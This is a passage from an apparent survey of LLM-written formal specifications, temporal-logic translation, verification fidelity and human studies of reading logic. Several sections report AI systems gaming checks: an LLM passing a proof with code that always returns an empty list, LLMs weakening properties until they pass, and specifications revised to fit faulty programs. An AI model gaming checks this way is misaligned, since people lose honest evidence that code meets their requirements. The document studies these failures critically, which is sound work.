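| ConfoNL, less ambiguous | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| SynthNL | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| SynthNL, less ambiguous | 97.4% | 100% |
| SpecNL | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 89.7% | 94.1% |

NeuroSTAR's effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 5.4. Removing ambiguous sentences had a larger effect, raising ordinary prompting's scores by 7 points on ConfoNL, a set of robot instructions, and by 21 points on SynthNL. Much of the measured error on these benchmarks was therefore disagreement about what a sentence meant.

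The ambiguous sentences included "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." The reference formula is still satisfied if the robot passes through AP2 on its way to AP1. Saha and colleagues argue that "first" should rule this out, since the writer presumably chose the word for a reason. They also found that 76% of the test pairs in LangNL appeared word for word in the training data. They removed these pairs before their own test, but earlier results on that benchmark may be largely due to memorisation.

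The researchers then tried the system on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for ConfoNL instructions. The four initial candidate formulas were all equivalent for 87% of the ConfoNL instructions but for only 25% of the legal sections. After revision, the system settled on a formula for all but one section, and one of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, people judged whether one short trace that violated the formula also broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84%. This test can reveal a formula that is too strong, but will rarely reveal one that is too weak. If a section forbids three things and the formula forbids only one of them, the trace would still show a real violation.

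### Asking for help when uncertain

Another approach is to have the system ask a person when its translation is uncertain. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses a success rate, such as 95%, and the paper proves that the system reaches it under certain assumptions.

The system builds the formula one piece at a time. At each step, it asks an LLM ten times for the next operator or basic statement and counts how often each answer comes up. LLMs can be consistently wrong, so these frequencies need calibrating. The researchers use D practice tasks whose correct formulas they know. For each task, they find the step at which the correct answer came up least often, across two LLMs. If its frequency there was f, the task's score is r = 1 − f. For a permitted failure rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest, and the threshold q is the score at position

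⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. On a new task, the system keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q. With 99 practice tasks and α = 0.05, for example, q is the 95th lowest score. If that is 0.7, the system keeps every answer that came up at least 3 times in 10.

If one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it queries the second LLM in the same way and keeps only the answers that both LLMs support. If more than one still remains, the user chooses.

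On robot delivery tasks, the system reached a success rate of 99% while needing the user's help at only 0.378% of the steps. In one comparison, the second LLM reduced the share of formulas that ever needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The tasks were fairly simple, though. Bayat and colleagues counted only 61 distinct formulas in them, none nearly as complex as the hardest random ones.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the practice tasks, so it wouldn't cover a system calibrated on deliveries and then used for drones over farm fields. It is also an average, so the system could fail on nearly every sentence containing "unless" if such sentences are rare. Finally, it assumes that the user always recognises the right answer, which may mean choosing between "until" and "eventually".

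### Models written by LLMs

Writing the system model for a model checker takes at least as much expertise as writing the formula. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers on LLMs that write formal or semi-formal models. Only seven of those papers generate models for a model checker. The review finds that LLMs are good at syntax and at repairing errors, but often get the meaning wrong.

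*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one LLM to plan a formal model from a description and another to write it. The user supplies the properties in plain language and the expected verdict for each. For example, the user expects that no run of a car model reaches a state where the car drives without a driver. A model checker tests the properties, and if a verdict differs from the expected one, an LLM receives the offending trace and revises the model, up to five times.

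After repair, all 40 systems in the evaluation gave the expected verdicts for all of their properties, compared with 75% before repair. Single LLMs that wrote the model without a plan or repair achieved this for 37.5% to 52.5% of the systems.

In the car example, the first model allowed the owner to start the engine, get out, and have the car drive off. PAT-Agent repairs this by requiring the driver to be inside before the car can start driving. This is a useful correction for someone designing a new car. But if the model is meant to describe an existing car that can drive off empty, the repair hides a dangerous fault. The 100% figure means that each model matched its user's expectations, which could be wrong about the real system.

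In *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), Claude works directly in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. Claude writes or changes the models and properties in conversation with a user, and UPPAAL checks them. The researchers tried this in seven case studies, each a single session. In one, Claude examined a conveyor belt that has to push black boxes off and let red ones pass. The existing model had one timer for all the boxes, so a second black box reset it before the first had reached the pusher, and the first box went past the pusher without being pushed off. Claude fixed this by giving each black box its own timer.

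The model checker, UPPAAL, also revealed an error in one of Claude's predictions. Claude predicted that a message in a communication network with slightly inaccurate clocks would miss its deadline with a probability of 1/64. UPPAAL found a second combination of clock errors that caused a miss, so the correct probability was 2/64.

Dolog and colleagues warn that an LLM can build the wrong model, state a property that is trivially true, or weaken a property until it passes. To guard against trivial properties, they recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. In the conveyor belt example, the properties failed when Claude put the single timer back.

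Weakened properties are harder to rule out. The user wanted every box to be sorted, but "every box is eventually sorted" failed because the model allowed the system to sit idle forever. The final property instead requires every box to be in the right place whenever the system can't move any further, so a belt that ran forever without sorting anything would also satisfy it. The property is still a sensible choice for this belt, and UPPAAL also confirmed that the fully sorted state can be reached.

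## Tests of whether a specification captures the requirement

One Dragon Hunt constraint requires every villager who goes to the cave to attack the dragon later. If no one ever goes, the checker still reports the constraint as satisfied, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. This problem, called vacuous satisfaction, shows up only when another constraint is violated. Here, that constraint requires an attack within 15 steps, and a village that stays at home violates it because attacks happen only in the cave.

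### Vacuity checks

A program can also check for vacuity directly. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes two checks for constraints on LLM-written circuits and programs. In the first, a model checker searches for a behaviour of the system in which the constraint's condition becomes true. If it proves that there is none, the constraint is vacuous. The second check ignores the system and tests the constraint against every conceivable behaviour. A constraint that always holds is a tautology, such as "the number of villagers farming is never negative".

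Trace checking allows a version of this test that takes less work. The Dragon Hunt checker could report how many obligations it opened for each "if … then" constraint. A count of zero would be a warning but not proof of a mistake, because someone might go to the cave in a game with another seed, and a rule for emergencies may rightly go unused when the manager plays well.

Assumptions about the environment can make a constraint vacuous too. In one of Shashank's experiments, an LLM formalised the requirements for a hardware queue, which stores items and releases them in order. The description included advice to users not to add items while the queue was full, and the LLM turned this advice into an assumption. Two of the LLM's constraints became vacuous as a result, presumably because they concerned what happens when someone adds an item to a full queue.

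These checks catch only constraints that require nothing at all. A constraint that applies in every game can still be far too loose.

### Breaking the controller on purpose

A mutation test makes one small change to a working controller, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than". The changed version is called a mutant. If the mutant breaks a constraint, the specification has detected the change. If it breaks none, the change points to behaviour that no constraint covers.

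For example, mutating a good Dragon Hunt manager could produce the earlier one whose warriors each attack once and then stand idle. That manager loses, but it usually breaks no constraint because the specification doesn't require a second attack.

Mutation scores are hard to interpret. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) studied a score for specifications of Java methods, which counts the mutants for which verification fails. For a method that swaps the case of a letter, 2 of the 33 mutants behaved exactly like the original, so no correct specification could have detected them. Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the specification rules out the mutant. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Most of the rest were timeouts and other verification failures.

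A mutation test also can't show that a specification is too strong if the specification accepts the original controller. For example, if the original manager keeps its farmers at home, testing its mutants won't reveal that the constraints reject a better manager that sends them to help finish off the dragon.

### Measuring with correct and altered outputs

Lahiri describes two measures that need examples but no working code. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o. A specification is sound on T if it accepts every pair (i, o). To measure completeness, a program alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

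completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

A specification that is not sound is too strong, and one with low completeness is too weak.

Lahiri discusses a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and to occur only once in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The table shows whether this result and four altered ones satisfy the specification.

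| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |

On this test, GPT-4's specification is sound but has a completeness of only 50%. It accepts the empty list because "if x is in the result, then x is in both lists" is always true when the result is empty. The cave constraint accepts a village that stays at home for the same reason. Replacing "if … then" with "if and only if" corrects the specification by requiring the result to also contain everything the lists share.

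The score depends heavily on which altered outputs the program tries. If it had tried only [2, 3, 5] and [2, 3, 3], GPT-4's specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore argues that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and LLMs make. Even so, the measures revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

### An empty list that passed the proof checker

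A weak specification matters more when an LLM writes code to satisfy it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave LLMs formal specifications and had them write both the code and a proof that the code was correct. One specification was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be sorted and, for every number x,

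x is in the result ⇔ x is in the list and occurs exactly once in the result.

An LLM wrote a function that always returns an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The specification uses an "if and only if" formula, but both sides refer to the result, so an empty result satisfies it. The left side is then false for every x, and so is the right side, because nothing occurs exactly once in an empty list. The formula accepts any selection of the input list's numbers that is in order and has no repeats. The file for this task contained a test that would have exposed the problem, with the expected result [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123].

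Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another formal language or from a description. Better LLMs have appeared since 2025 and would solve more of these tasks, but proving that code meets a weak specification still doesn't show that it meets the requirement.

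### Assertions inside a program

The specifications above concern only a function's final result. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies assertions at points inside a program, which are a little closer to constraints on a trace. Its example program merges overlapping intervals. The assertion "there are at least zero intervals" is too weak to detect any error. An assertion can also express the right property at the wrong time, since "no two intervals overlap" is true at the end but too strong before merging.

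In one study, three small LLMs added assertions to correct programs. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for correctness, which measures whether the assertions hold on correct runs. It scored only 0.26 for completeness, which measures whether they fail on mutants that reach the same point. Training models on assertions that had passed both tests then raised completeness more than fourfold in the best case.

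### Specifications that verifiers accepted

Misu and colleagues extended these measures to preconditions, which state what must be true before a method runs. For the method that swaps a letter's case, an LLM wrote a precondition that the character lies between "A" and "z", and a postcondition that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter. A verifier accepted this specification, but the postcondition is too weak, because it would allow "a" to become "Q", and the precondition is too strong, because it excludes "+", which the method correctly leaves unchanged. A single score can't show that the two parts need opposite repairs, so Spec-Harness gives each part one score for strictness and another for weakness.

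The researchers applied it to 14,936 specifications that two older tools and six LLMs had written for 782 Java methods and that a verifier had already accepted. Of the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 1,888 were the original program with nothing added. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest acceptance rate, at 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks. But in 90.7% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the verifier had only proved what the method does in situations that can't occur.

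These scores measure how much of the code's behaviour a specification captures, because the LLMs wrote the specifications from the code, without a plain-language requirement, and the outputs treated as correct came from running the same code. If the code is wrong, a specification can score well by describing the mistake. The scores are also only a rough guide, because the combined pass mark agreed with human judgement for 67 of 100 specifications.

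The scores are still useful as feedback. On the easier benchmark, the coding agent Codex, using a newer LLM, reached the pass mark on 60% of the tasks without the scores and 75% with them. On the harder benchmark, the share rose from 25% to 41%. The final scoring used tests that the agent had never seen. Claude Code also wrote more good specifications with the feedback, but stronger specifications are harder to prove, and the share that passed the verifier on the easier benchmark fell from 86% to 74%.

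### What "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide verification into three questions:

- Acceptance: does the verifier accept the program?
- Binding: does the proof refer to a separately written specification?
- Fidelity: does that specification capture the requirement?

In their first experiment, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier system in which an LLM writes each program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny had checked such things as whether the code terminates, but not whether it computes the right answer.

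The title makes the result sound worse than it is. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the LLM was following its instructions, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. A postcondition can also be good without referring to a separate specification, and one that refers to a specification that is always true passes the binding check. The experiment shows that the acceptance rate carried almost no information about correctness, not that the code was bad.

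The second experiment tested fidelity with a system that Vempaty and colleagues built, in which every proof must refer to a separate specification. On one set of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

Of the 1,316 programs that passed on the second set, only 535 (40.7%) also passed all of that benchmark's further checks, which include whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. A correct program can therefore have a faulty specification, and anyone who later used that specification to check a new version of the program could accept a serious mistake.

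### Specifications written next to faulty code

All of these studies began with correct code or had the LLM write new code, but someone who asks for a specification usually doesn't know whether the code is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this situation with 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, including 903 faulty ones that a faithful specification should reject. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each wrote specifications from the contest problem and the program, without being told whether the program was correct.

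The table combines the results of the three LLMs on the faulty programs.

| Result | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 979 | 36.1% |
| Rejected the program, faithful to the problem | 676 | 25.0% |
| Rejected the program, but for a wrong reason | 368 | 13.6% |
| Rejected the program, could not be classified | 501 | 18.5% |
| Accepted the program, misled by the code | 111 | 4.1% |
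| Accepted the program, too weak | 74 | 2.7% |

A specification is "misled" if it describes what the faulty code does instead of what the problem asks for. Among the 185 specifications that accepted faulty code, misled ones outnumbered weak ones by three to two. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of the 33 such specifications were misled.

A program assigned these labels by running tests. It agreed only moderately with people who labelled a sample of 150, but they also found more misled specifications than weak ones (48 compared with 27). The LLMs' reasoning modes were switched off, so current models with reasoning would probably do better.

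Vacuity checks and mutation tests are meant to find constraints that require too little. A specification that reflects a faulty program's behavior can require a great deal and still pass both. If it describes that program exactly, it will detect every mutant that behaves differently, including any that fixes the fault.

The verifier's pass rate can be higher when specifications copy the code. For the correct programs, 22.7% of the specifications passed when the LLM received only the code, compared with 18.5% when it also received the problem. One problem defined the number of cells in a growing shape step by step. An LLM that read the problem used the same step-by-step definition in its specification, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, matched it. An LLM that had only the code copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once,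 but it didn't show that the formula gives the number of cells defined in the problem.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with HoarePrompt, which has an LLM reason about the program in plain language and then judge it. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs, was 0.91. The formal specifications scored 0.26, which is worse than guessing. However, they counted the rejection of a faulty program as a success only if the formal specification was also faithful. If every such rejection counted, GPT-5.5's specifications would score about 0.6 on the full set. This is still much lower than HoarePrompt's score, mainly because about three quarters of the correct programs failed verification.

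### Why errors coincide

When one LLM writes both the code and the specification, the same mistake can enter both in two ways. The LLM can read the code while writing the specification and copy the code's behaviour into it. It can also misread the requirement the same way both times, as happened with the gripper program.

Hiding the code only prevents the LLM from copying it. When Wang and colleagues had the LLM work out what the problem required before it saw the code, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680. Up to three rounds of revision raised it to 799, but revision made GPT-5.5's results slightly worse. The LLM sometimes revised a faithful specification until it fitted the faulty program.

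Tests can detect shared mistakes if the expected outputs come from somewhere else, such as a person, a simulated plant or the dragon's remaining health. Tests that the same LLM writes are much weaker evidence. Shashank asked three versions of Claude to write code and tests for ten short requests. Every program passed all of its own tests, as many as 745, but violated its request. The violations were unavoidable because each request contained a planted contradiction. The LLMs mentioned the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries, but the test results gave no sign of it.

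One request describes an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more and requires that adding items never lowers the total. An order of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while an order of $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. The three LLMs resolved this contradiction differently. They all made the same choice in each of the other nine tasks, so comparing their programs would not have revealed the contradictions in those tasks.

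### Independent readings

Shashank's system, the Formal Context Protocol (FCP), has two LLMs formalise each requirement separately, without seeing the code or each other's formula. As in NeuroSTAR, a program then looks for a behaviour that one formula allows and the other forbids, but in FCP the person who wrote the request judges that behaviour by answering a question about an example, such as whether a particular order should include shipping. FCP also checks for vacuity and for contradictions between requirements, and it can do much of this before any code exists.

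Shashank tried it on four hardware designs, including the queue and an arbiter, which decides which device goes next. Only 44 of the LLMs' 98 formalisations had the intended meaning. The others differed in timing, conditions or how they settled conflicts. When a verifier checked faulty designs against the LLMs' formulas, it wrongly certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%) as met, whereas FCP certified none.

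A system that never certified anything would also score zero, so FCP's acceptance rate also matters. On the reference designs, it accepted 31 of 104 formalised requirements without review, compared with 92 for the LLMs' own formulas. A person has to review the other 73, and Shashank did not measure how long that takes.

The two LLMs disagreed on 45 requirements, and in every case at least one of them was wrong. This is nearly true by definition, because two formulas with different meanings can't both match the same reference. The cases of agreement are more informative, since there were only 11 and both LLMs were wrong in two of them. Both LLMs had taken an ambiguous sentence about the arbiter literally, although it was meant to say that the devices take turns.

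The same thing happened with the code. FCP certified 3 of the 33 violations in the ten tasks, all three in the gift card task. Loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the balance may not exceed $500. The request requires the program to refuse "a load that would take it over" the limit, but doesn't specify whether the bonus counts. Both formalisers and all three programmers counted it, so the programs refused a load of $495.01, which the literal wording allows.

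Shashank then added another LLM and told it to adopt whichever reading the others had not chosen. This removed the three false certificates, but Shashank designed the step after seeing the failure. The step also works only where someone has noticed that a phrase is ambiguous.

For short requests, telling an LLM to ask about anything unclear is an alternative to FCP that takes far less work. On flawed versions of 20 standard programming problems, an LLM given this instruction asked questions in roughly 56 of 60 cases. FCP, using the same LLM, asked a question backed by a concrete analysis in 34 of 53. FCP's advantage there is the evidence it attaches to its questions. All the LLMs in these experiments were versions of Claude, and Shashank planted most of the defects, so results might differ with other models and naturally occurring mistakes.

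### From single functions to controllers

Most of this evidence comes from single functions. Lahiri, Bursuc and colleagues, Misu and colleagues, Vempaty and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all studied code that receives an input and returns a result. The assertions that Le-Anh and colleagues studied also belong to short programs that finish and return an answer. Only Shashank's experiments include systems that act over many steps, namely the hardware designs, a customer-service agent, and a few programs that remember earlier calls.

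Those experiments suggest that the tests are harder to apply to behavior over time. Three faulty versions of the gift-card program met certain requirements on every sequence of up to ten calls, then broke them at calls 21, 41 and 4,155. In the customer-service agent, six of eight planted faults had no visible effect as long as the LLM inside it followed its rules. A mutation test in a simulation where the LLM always followed its rules would have missed those six faults and wrongly suggested that the specification was too weak.

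For a controller, an acceptable trace is the equivalent of a correct output. People who had not seen the formulas would have to judge recorded runs, including runs from managers that play in unusual ways. The share of acceptable runs that the constraints accept would show whether they are too strong, and the share of unacceptable runs they reject would show whether they are too weak.

Altering a trace is also harder than altering a list. If someone deletes an attack from a Dragon Hunt trace, the dragon's health is wrong at every later step, so a constraint might reject the trace for an irrelevant reason. Changing the controller and playing the game again is safer. Because the dragon's attacks are random, both the original controller and the mutant must play many games, and a constraint detects the mutant only if the mutant violates it clearly more often than the original does.

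The more important question is whether better scores lead to better controllers. Smart Farm would be a good place to test this, because crop damage can be measured independently of the constraints. Researchers could have several people write constraints from the same sentences, score each set on judged traces and mutants, and use each set to repair managers. If managers repaired with higher-scoring sets lost less of the crop, the scores would be worth using on systems without such an independent measure.

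## Studies of people reading formal requirements

VeriPlan and the system that Bayat and colleagues built for a simulated vehicle both translate each formula back into English and leave the user to decide whether the formula is right. Researchers often assume that people can judge a specification. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to people. None of these papers had tested the claim on anyone besides its own authors.

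### Judging a whole specification

Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment with 62 adults, mostly from the general public. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The team wins if it brings the flag home without running into an opponent. Each specification came with a map, and participants chose one of three answers:

- Valid: every run that satisfies the specification wins.
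- Invalid: no run can satisfy it.
- Invalid: some run satisfies it but loses.

In the earlier notation, they had to decide whether F, the behaviours the formula accepts, lies within U, the behaviours someone wants.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning run.

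Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Even in English, a reader has to work out everything a set of rules allows.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right. With only 13 experts, the study could have missed a difference that small, but an expert's confidence is not a good reason to skip other checks.

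*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 55 people that tried to make participants think harder about what a specification allows. The robot now had to reach a goal within 30 steps, and the only answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw runs before answering. For "valid", they drew three winning runs that satisfied the specification, and for "invalid", one losing run that satisfied it. For one of these groups, a program rejected any run that broke the specification.

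| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing runs took about twice as long. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the specification. Drawing runs correctly did not prevent mistakes either, since three winning runs do not rule out a losing one. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn runs that satisfied it.

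One participant used a better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could do this search and show people the edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the formula.

The researchers could have used a model checker to answer every question in both experiments, because they had defined winning exactly. They used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to state, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", and people would probably do no better with those intentions.

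### Misconceptions about LTL

People also misunderstand individual operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after a research talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* reports their surveys of students in three years of a logic course and of 29 researchers who had seen LTL before. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped to separate misconceptions from slips.

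Most questions concerned a panel of coloured lights. The table gives the main misconceptions, using the names from the study.

| Misconception | Formula | Meaning | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | `red ⇒ X X X red` | If red is on at the first step, it is on three steps later | Whenever red is on, it is on three steps later |
| Implicit F | `red` | Red is on at the first step | Red comes on at some point |
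| Weak U | `red U blue` | Blue comes on at some point, and red is on until then | Blue may never come on, as long as red stays on |
| Exclusive U | `red U blue` | As above, and red may stay on afterwards | Red must go off when blue comes on |
| Bad state index | `G (red ⇒ blue)` | Blue is on whenever red is on | Blue comes on one step after red |

Half of the students made the Weak U error in one round, and 9 of the 11 made it in the last. The same error also seems to explain the doubtful reference formula for the spacecraft's "unless" requirement. The experts who checked that formula had accepted it.

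Implicit G was the most common error when people wrote formulas. It can make a constraint on a controller useless. Suppose a game designer wants "whenever there are warriors in the cave, someone attacks" and writes

`warriors_in_cave ⇒ attack`

instead of `G (warriors_in_cave ⇒ attack)`. In LTL, the shorter formula applies only to the first step. Everyone starts in the village, so its condition is false and every game satisfies it, even one in which the warriors stand idle in the cave throughout. In FCL, the checker applies an "if … then" constraint at every step, so the shorter version would work there. Someone who had learned one of the two logics could easily misread the other.

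People made more errors when writing formulas than when reading them. The students in the last two course rounds got 47% of their formulas and 23% to 24% of their English translations wrong. For the researchers, the figures were 28% and 15%.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected over 3,000 more answers for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Their 24 most experienced respondents came mainly from a research symposium on temporal logic over finite traces. These experts were wrong on 8% of the questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula, 20% of those about describing a formula in English, and 34% of those about writing a formula. The error rate for traces is lower partly because those questions had only two possible answers, so guesses were often right. If the experts guessed whenever they didn't know, an error rate of 8% would mean that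 they didn't know roughly 17% of the answers, which is close to the 20% error rate for describing formulas in English.

Some of the experts also wrote `F (red ∧ X G ¬red)` for "red is on exactly once", which is too weak. This formula requires red to be on at some point and off from then on, but it allows red to have been on any number of times before that.

### Translating a formula back into English

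A literal translation of a formula can hide these misconceptions. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, compare two requirements for a robot:

- "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination."
- "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full."

Most people who read "the motor stays on until the robot reaches its destination" would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but they would not expect a robot that "stays at the dock until its battery is full" to leave the moment it is charged. The formula `motor_on U at_destination` lets the motor keep running after the robot arrives. A program that translates the formula back into English by fixed rules would probably produce something close to the original sentence about the motor, and the user would confirm it. To require the motor to be off when the robot arrives, the formula has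 to be `motor_on U (at_destination ∧ ¬motor_on)`.

Fixed rules can also produce confusing sentences. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an online tutor that generates its own exercises. The tutor uses natural wording for common patterns, such as "whenever … eventually …", and translates other formulas piece by piece. It turns `F (n ⇒ G z)` into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which the researchers call confusing. About 254 people had used the tutor by April 2025, and 23% of their answers were wrong. The Implicit G misconception accounted for 29% of the errors, the largest share.

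### Explanations and timelines

An LLM can write a more natural explanation, but it may sound right even if the formula is wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, the August 2026 test on 15 free-form requirements, the LLMs also wrote a short explanation of each formula, linking phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. Single-attempt success ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2, so users would still have to recognise the wrong formulas.

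The hardest requirement came from a system with an automatic mode. An operator may override this mode manually, except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote

`G ((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) ⇒ X override_allowed)`

which means that if the automatic mode is on and neither condition applies, the system allows an override at the next step. The formula never forbids an override during EMCON or HERO. It has the same fault as the property that required a lamp to be on in the right situation but never required it to be off. An accurate explanation might be "an override is allowed when neither EMCON nor HERO is active". Most people would take that to mean that it is forbidden otherwise, so they would accept the formula.

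The researchers found the explanations helpful when marking difficult formulas. They also recommend ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline, for developers who don't know temporal logic. They didn't test either aid on such developers. A timeline might well help with Implicit G, because it can show which steps a formula covers. It seems less likely to help with the override, where the problem is something the formula leaves out.

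### Asking about examples

A single example run in which the system allows an override during EMCON would expose the mistake about overrides, because anyone who knew the requirement would reject that run. Examples can help experts too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example behaviours for a formula. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations.

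TiCoder, the system that asks users about examples where candidate programs disagree, provides the best evidence from an experiment. In one of Lahiri's examples, the user wants the elements that two lists share, and TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers "no", TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. To choose a question, it counts how many candidate programs pass a test, p, and how many fail it, f, and picks the test with the highest value of

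min(p, f) / max(p, f).

An even split scores 1. Either answer then removes half of the candidates.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each programmer did three tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct program among five. They did one task without answering any questions. In another, they first decided whether each of two tests should pass, and in the remaining task they first supplied the expected outputs themselves. In both of these tasks, the paper's tool, TiCoder, then removed the programs that disagreed with their answers.

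| Version | Correct judgements | Reported mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 45 |
| Pass or fail | 84% | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not. Correct answers to the questions left three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to at most 33%, so luck explains little of the improvement.

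One task shows why supplying outputs was harder than checking them. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. Because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, they recommend letting users skip a question.

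PICK, which Prasad and colleagues presented in 2026, applies the same idea to temporal logic. An LLM proposes several formulas, and a program adds variants that contain known misconceptions. As in FCP, the user then judges examples on which two formulas disagree, in this case traces. For "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", two candidates are:

- A: `red ∧ F G ¬red`
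- B: `¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)`

| Trace (the light then stays off) | Fits the requirement? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, off | yes | rejects | accepts |
| on, on, off | no | accepts | rejects |

Either trace is enough to choose B, and the user never has to read a formula. If the user's answers rule out every candidate, PICK reports that. In a study with people who knew essentially no LTL, the median number of traces they judged was 8 with three candidates and 13 with nine. These figures suggest that the work is manageable, but they do not measure accuracy. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that learns the formula itself from a person who labels traces and answers plain-language questions. The researchers have not yet studied the method with human users.

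### What a domain expert could check

A farmer who can't read Python or temporal logic may still notice in an example run that the drones have left a field unprotected. Example runs are therefore a more promising way to consult domain experts than formulas or paraphrases, but the evidence is indirect. TiCoder's participants were programmers, who could also run the code. The traces in PICK's example have one light and a few steps, whereas a run of a drone fleet has many drones moving at once. Such a run would probably be easier to judge as an animation than as a table. No experiment described here had farmers or building engineers judge both runs and formulas for their own systems.

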